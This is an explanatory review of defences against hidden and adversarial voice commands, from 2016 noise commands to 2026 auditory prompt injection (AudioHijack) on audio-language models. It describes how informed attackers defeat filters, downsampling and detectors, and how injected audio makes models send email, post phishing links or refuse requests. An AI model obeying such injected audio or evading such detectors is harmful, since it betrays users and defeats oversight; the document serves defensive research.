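Adversarial training has produced the most robust image classifiers, but Abdullah and colleagues argued in their 2020 review that it suits speech recognition less well. It lowers accuracy on ordinary input, which users of a voice assistant would soon notice. It may also do nothing against commands distorted by signal processing, because these produce almost the same coefficients as normal speech, so the network can hardly distinguish the two. Most proposed defences warn the owner, check who is speaking, degrade the sound or detect the attack. The review compares five detectors and lists only one as effective against an attacker who knows how it works.

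### Warning the owner or asking for confirmation

When Carlini and colleagues published their noise commands in 2016, they knew of no device that defended against them. The simplest remedy they considered was a beep, a vibration or a flashing light whenever the device accepts a command. An attacker could drown out the beep, but the noise might startle the owner. The attacker could also try to cancel the beep by playing the same tone half a wavelength out of step. The team modelled this under assumptions that made cancellation much easier than in a real room, and still found it nearly impossible.

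Warning signals depend on the owner's response. A beep helps only if someone hears it and can still undo the action, and people often ignore security warnings. "Hidden Voice Commands" relies on earlier research for this point and does not test the signals on users. "DolphinAttack" also notes that an attacker can use the first commands to dim the screen and lower the volume, which would make later warnings easier to miss.

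Asking the owner to confirm a command by saying "yes" adds little security, because the attacker can hide the answer in the same recording. The question has to change each time and be hard for a machine to answer. Audio CAPTCHAs, which ask people to type or repeat distorted speech, are meant to meet both requirements. Carlini and colleagues cut up 50 challenges each from reCaptcha and NLP Captcha and sent the pieces to Google's speech recogniser. It perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of the reCaptcha challenges and more than half of the NLP Captcha ones. People find these challenges hard too, so reCaptcha also accepted answers that were almost right. An attacker would still need equipment near the device to hear the challenge and reply.

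*aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) proposes building audio CAPTCHAs from adversarial examples, so that speech recognisers transcribe them incorrectly. But any method that helps a voice assistant recover the original words would also help a machine solve the CAPTCHA.

### Checking who is speaking

By 2016, Google and Apple offered a feature that checked whether a voice matched the owner's. Carlini and colleagues objected that such a check sometimes rejects the owner, who may then switch it off. It also needs recordings of every user, which is awkward for a smart speaker shared by a family and impossible for a public kiosk.

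A copied voice can defeat the check. The team cited a system that imitated George W. Bush from about ten minutes of his speech. A 2025 attack that sent ultrasound through a table needed about five seconds of the victim's voice. The team did not determine whether a distorted recording of the owner would still pass as the owner. The signal-processing attacks of 2019 suggest that it would, since two Microsoft systems still identified the right speaker.

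A liveness detector looks for signs that a sound came from a loudspeaker rather than a person, so it might catch a cloned voice. In their review, Abdullah and colleagues point out that most of these detectors use a machine-learning model, which an attacker can also fool. Some need extra sensors, and manufacturers have little room for added costs. One detector worked only within 6 cm, but an attacker's loudspeaker could be almost 6 metres from the device in an average American room. Blue and colleagues' detector, the only one the review lists as withstanding an informed attacker, worked at 5 metres. Liveness detection would not obviously help against a laser or an altered file, since neither involves a loudspeaker.

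### Degrading the sound

A recogniser can only just transcribe distorted commands, so a slight loss of quality may stop them from being recognised. Carlini and colleagues wrote a filter that keeps only a random share of a recording's samples. They tested it with Google's recogniser on 16,440 normal and 27,589 distorted recordings, without background noise.

| Samples kept | Distorted commands transcribed correctly | Accuracy lost on normal speech |
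|---|---|---|
| All | 41.74% | None |
| 92% | 26.60% | 1.06 points |
| 80% | 7.49% | 14.35 points |

Neither filter setting both lets normal speech through and effectively eliminates hidden commands, although the paper concludes that a filter can be tuned to do so. Keeping 92% of the samples reduced the attack's success by only about a third, and keeping 80% would make the assistant irritating to use.

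The team did not test the filter against an attacker who knew about it. They argued that an attacker can't predict which samples the filter will discard. But the attacker could run each candidate through the filter many times and choose one that usually survives. Later attacks on image defences did something similar by averaging over the defences' random choices.

"CommanderSong", a 2018 paper on hiding commands in songs, proposed two defences that transcribe a sound before and after changing it, and raise an alarm if the texts differ. The first adds noise, which at 15 dB below the recording stopped nearly all the songs made for direct input. Songs made to be played through loudspeakers usually still worked, because they had been designed to withstand random noise.

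The second defence lowers the audio's sampling rate. At 70% of the original rate, the attack's success rate fell to 0% for songs fed directly to the recogniser and 8% for songs played through a loudspeaker, though the songs had not been designed to withstand this change. The recogniser still recognised 91% of ordinary commands, so roughly one in eleven could set off a false alarm.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested similar defences against an attacker who knew about them. They adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. When the defence lowers the sampling rate, the attacker computes the perturbation on the samples that remain. When it rounds samples to multiples of 256, the attacker makes every change a multiple of 256 so that it survives the rounding. For example, a sample of 1,000 rounds to 1,024. Adding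 100 doesn't change the rounded value, but adding 256 raises it by the full 256, to 1,280.

The table gives the results for two collections of recordings. It shows the perturbation's peak as a share of the recording's peak, converted from the paper's decibel figures.

| Defence | Success of the informed attacker | Perturbation's peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported in this test | About 1.6% |
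| Half the sampling rate | 90% to 92% | 8.5% to 9% |
| Rounding to multiples of 256 | 98% to 100% | 28% to 34% |
| Replacing samples with a local median | 96% to 98% | About 7% |

None of the defences stopped the attack, but all of them made it louder. Yang and colleagues write that listeners can ignore the increase caused by rounding. This is hard to believe, because rounding raised the perturbation to about 18 to 20 times its former amplitude. Someone nearby would probably hear noise, though not necessarily a command.

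*aaeCAPTCHA* cites several studies that propose MP3 compression, but Carlini and Wagner had already made perturbations that survived it in 2018.

### Recognising distorted speech and ultrasound

Carlini and colleagues also trained a logistic regression classifier to separate normal recordings from distorted ones, using the average and spread of various features of the sound. It caught 99.8% of distorted commands made by the same black-box method as its training examples, and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal recordings. It wrongly rejected only 0.8% of 569 recordings of people with different accents.

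The classifier caught 69.3% of 51 commands from the team's white-box attack on Sphinx, which were not in its training data. These commands were not designed to evade a classifier, and an attacker who designed commands for that purpose would probably do better. The paper acknowledges that hidden commands that defeat both the filter and the classifier may be possible.

Ultrasonic attacks need different defences, because the recogniser receives something close to ordinary speech. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound. For existing microphones, they propose adding a circuit before the device's low-pass filter. The circuit would detect ultrasound whose strength varies like speech, recover the command from it and subtract that command from the recording. Normal speech should be unchanged, since it has no matching copy in the ultrasound.

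These measures do not protect against noise commands or altered songs, which use audible sound. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) note more generally in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* that a defence may reduce one type of attack but remain vulnerable to another.

Software can look for traces that the conversion leaves in the recording. When the microphone squares the signal, it produces the command m(t) and a distortion proportional to m(t)². If a voice contains tones at 600 and 750 Hz, squaring adds a tone at their difference, 150 Hz. Zhang and colleagues found that a normal recording and one recovered from ultrasound differed between 500 and 1,000 Hz. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 15 features of the sound.

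The detector sorted all 14 test recordings correctly, seven of each kind, but the test was very small. Even if the recordings were independent, seven successes out of seven would be compatible with a true detection rate of only about 65%. The recordings also all used synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri".

Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who tried to remove the traces. In principle, the attacker could replace 1 + m(t) in the transmitted signal with its square root. Squaring then gives 1 + m(t), without the m(t)² distortion. The square root spreads the signal over more frequencies, which could make it audible or harder for a loudspeaker to play. This method also might not remove the differences that the classifier used.

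### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Yang and colleagues also proposed a detector based on the way speech unfolds over time. If someone plays a recogniser the first half of a normal sentence, the transcript should match the beginning of the full transcript. An adversarial perturbation may depend on the rest of the recording, so cutting it short can spoil the result. The detector works as follows:

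1. Transcribe the whole recording.
2. Transcribe only the first part, for example the first half.
3. Compare that text with an equally long piece from the start of the full transcript.
4. Raise an alarm if the word error rate between them is too high.

In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed the first half of a normal recording almost correctly, with "raps" in place of "rats". After the attack, it transcribed the full recording as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment" and the first half as "he goes cancer".

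The team measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random altered recording as more suspicious than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the detector scored 0.930 on one collection and 0.936 on the other. It also flagged every song with hidden commands that the team had obtained.

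Unlike most designers of the time, Yang and colleagues tried several attacks on their own detector. Altering only the first half of the recording worked 2% of the time. Attacking the halves separately and joining them failed, because the joined recording no longer produced the text the attacker wanted. The most effective attack optimised the whole recording and its first part together. It lowered the AUC to 0.607, not far above guessing, when the attacker knew where the detector would cut the recording. When the detector chose the cut at random, between 20% and 80% of the way through, the AUC stayed at 0.785 even against an attacker who had prepared for three cuts. They concluded that the random version was robust.

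In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including this detector. They noted a warning sign in the detector's original tests, where the attack did not always succeed even with no limit on the perturbation, as in some tests of image defences.

Their attack minimised nearly the same quantity as the best of Yang and colleagues' attempts:

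loss(x + δ, t) + loss(first part of x + δ, beginning of t)

The beginning of t has to come from the final target sentence. If the attacker pushes the first part towards the recogniser's current transcription of the whole recording, the two terms conflict until the attack is nearly finished. The team optimised for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at once, and the result also held for cuts in between.

The attack produced the chosen sentence and fooled the detector every time. The median peak change was 46 steps on the 16-bit scale, compared with 41 without the detector, an increase of about 1 dB. Yang and colleagues had not released the code for their attack, so Tramèr and colleagues could not establish why it had failed. The descriptions of the two attacks were so similar that the difference in results probably came from details of the search. Errors of this kind also made many image defences look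 strong.

### Rebuilding the speech from a compressed copy

*WaveGuard* (2021) returns to the idea of comparing transcripts before and after a change, and adds two ways of rebuilding the speech. One reduces the sound to its mel-band energies, discards the phase and estimates a new waveform from what is left. The other, linear predictive coding, describes each sample as a weighted sum of earlier ones plus a remainder:

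x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + a₂₀x(n−20) + e(n)

The weights a describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract over 25 milliseconds, and this shape carries much of the information that identifies a speech sound. WaveGuard keeps the weights and replaces the remainder e(n) with random noise. A perturbation can therefore survive only by changing the weights, which also changes the speech sounds.

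The defence correctly classified 95% to 100% of recordings for three attacks designed to produce a chosen sentence, including Carlini and Wagner's, when the attackers did not account for it. Accuracy fell to 83% to 92% for a universal perturbation, which only garbles the transcript and so leaves less of a difference to detect. The simpler changes, such as rounding and filtering, worked about as well as the two new ones. The processing takes under a second on an ordinary processor, but the recogniser has to run twice.

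For an informed attacker, the paper uses

c · ‖δ‖² + c₁ · loss(x + δ, t) + c₂ · loss(g(x + δ), t)

where g is the change that WaveGuard applies. The attacker wants the same target sentence with and without it. The paper reports that neither way of rebuilding the speech is easy to get past, and that beating the mel version takes clearly perceptible noise.

This test is better evidence than one that ignores the defence, but the designers chose and ran the attack themselves, as Yang and colleagues had. Audible noise may also do little to hinder attackers, since listeners who noticed it in the altered songs still could not make out the commands.

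### Protecting voice agents in 2026

Abdullah and colleagues advised defenders in 2020 to concentrate on black-box attacks because few attackers have a commercial recogniser's weights. In the team's tests, recordings optimised for one recogniser also rarely fooled another, even one with the same design and training data. Some companies now publish models closely related to the voice agents they sell, which weakens this protection. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* reports that recordings made on the open Voxtral-Mini also worked on Mistral AI's larger commercial Voxtral-Small, with success rates from 14% for phishing links to 65% for making it refuse requests.

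The same paper tested several defences against its attack, AudioHijack. Adding a warning and examples of attacks to the model's instructions lowered most of the attack's success rates by less than 7 percentage points. Asking the model whether its reply fitted the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal recordings. This check was nearly useless against attacks that made the model reply that the audio was empty or refuse to help, because such replies look harmless.

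Detection worked better when the researchers hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much its output changed. This method had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85, but at the threshold where the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, both were still 21% to 36%. WaveGuard's AUC was below 0.6, even though AudioHijack was not adapted to evade it. The comparison is not entirely fair to WaveGuard. These models answer questions instead of transcribing, so the researchers had to make WaveGuard compare logits instead of texts. They also left out the version that rebuilds speech from mel-band energies.

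The best detector used attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the reply. AudioHijack works partly by shifting attention from the user's request to the altered recording. A classifier trained to detect this shift caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. After the researchers changed the attack to shift attention less, the classifier caught 69% of attacks, and 90% of its alarms were correct. The change lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

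Asking the user before acting, one of the options from 2016, also had some effect. The calendar attack succeeded 59% of the time on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked before sending email, and 83% and 95% of the time on the other two open models. This behaviour had not been added as a defence, and the attack was not designed to suppress the question.
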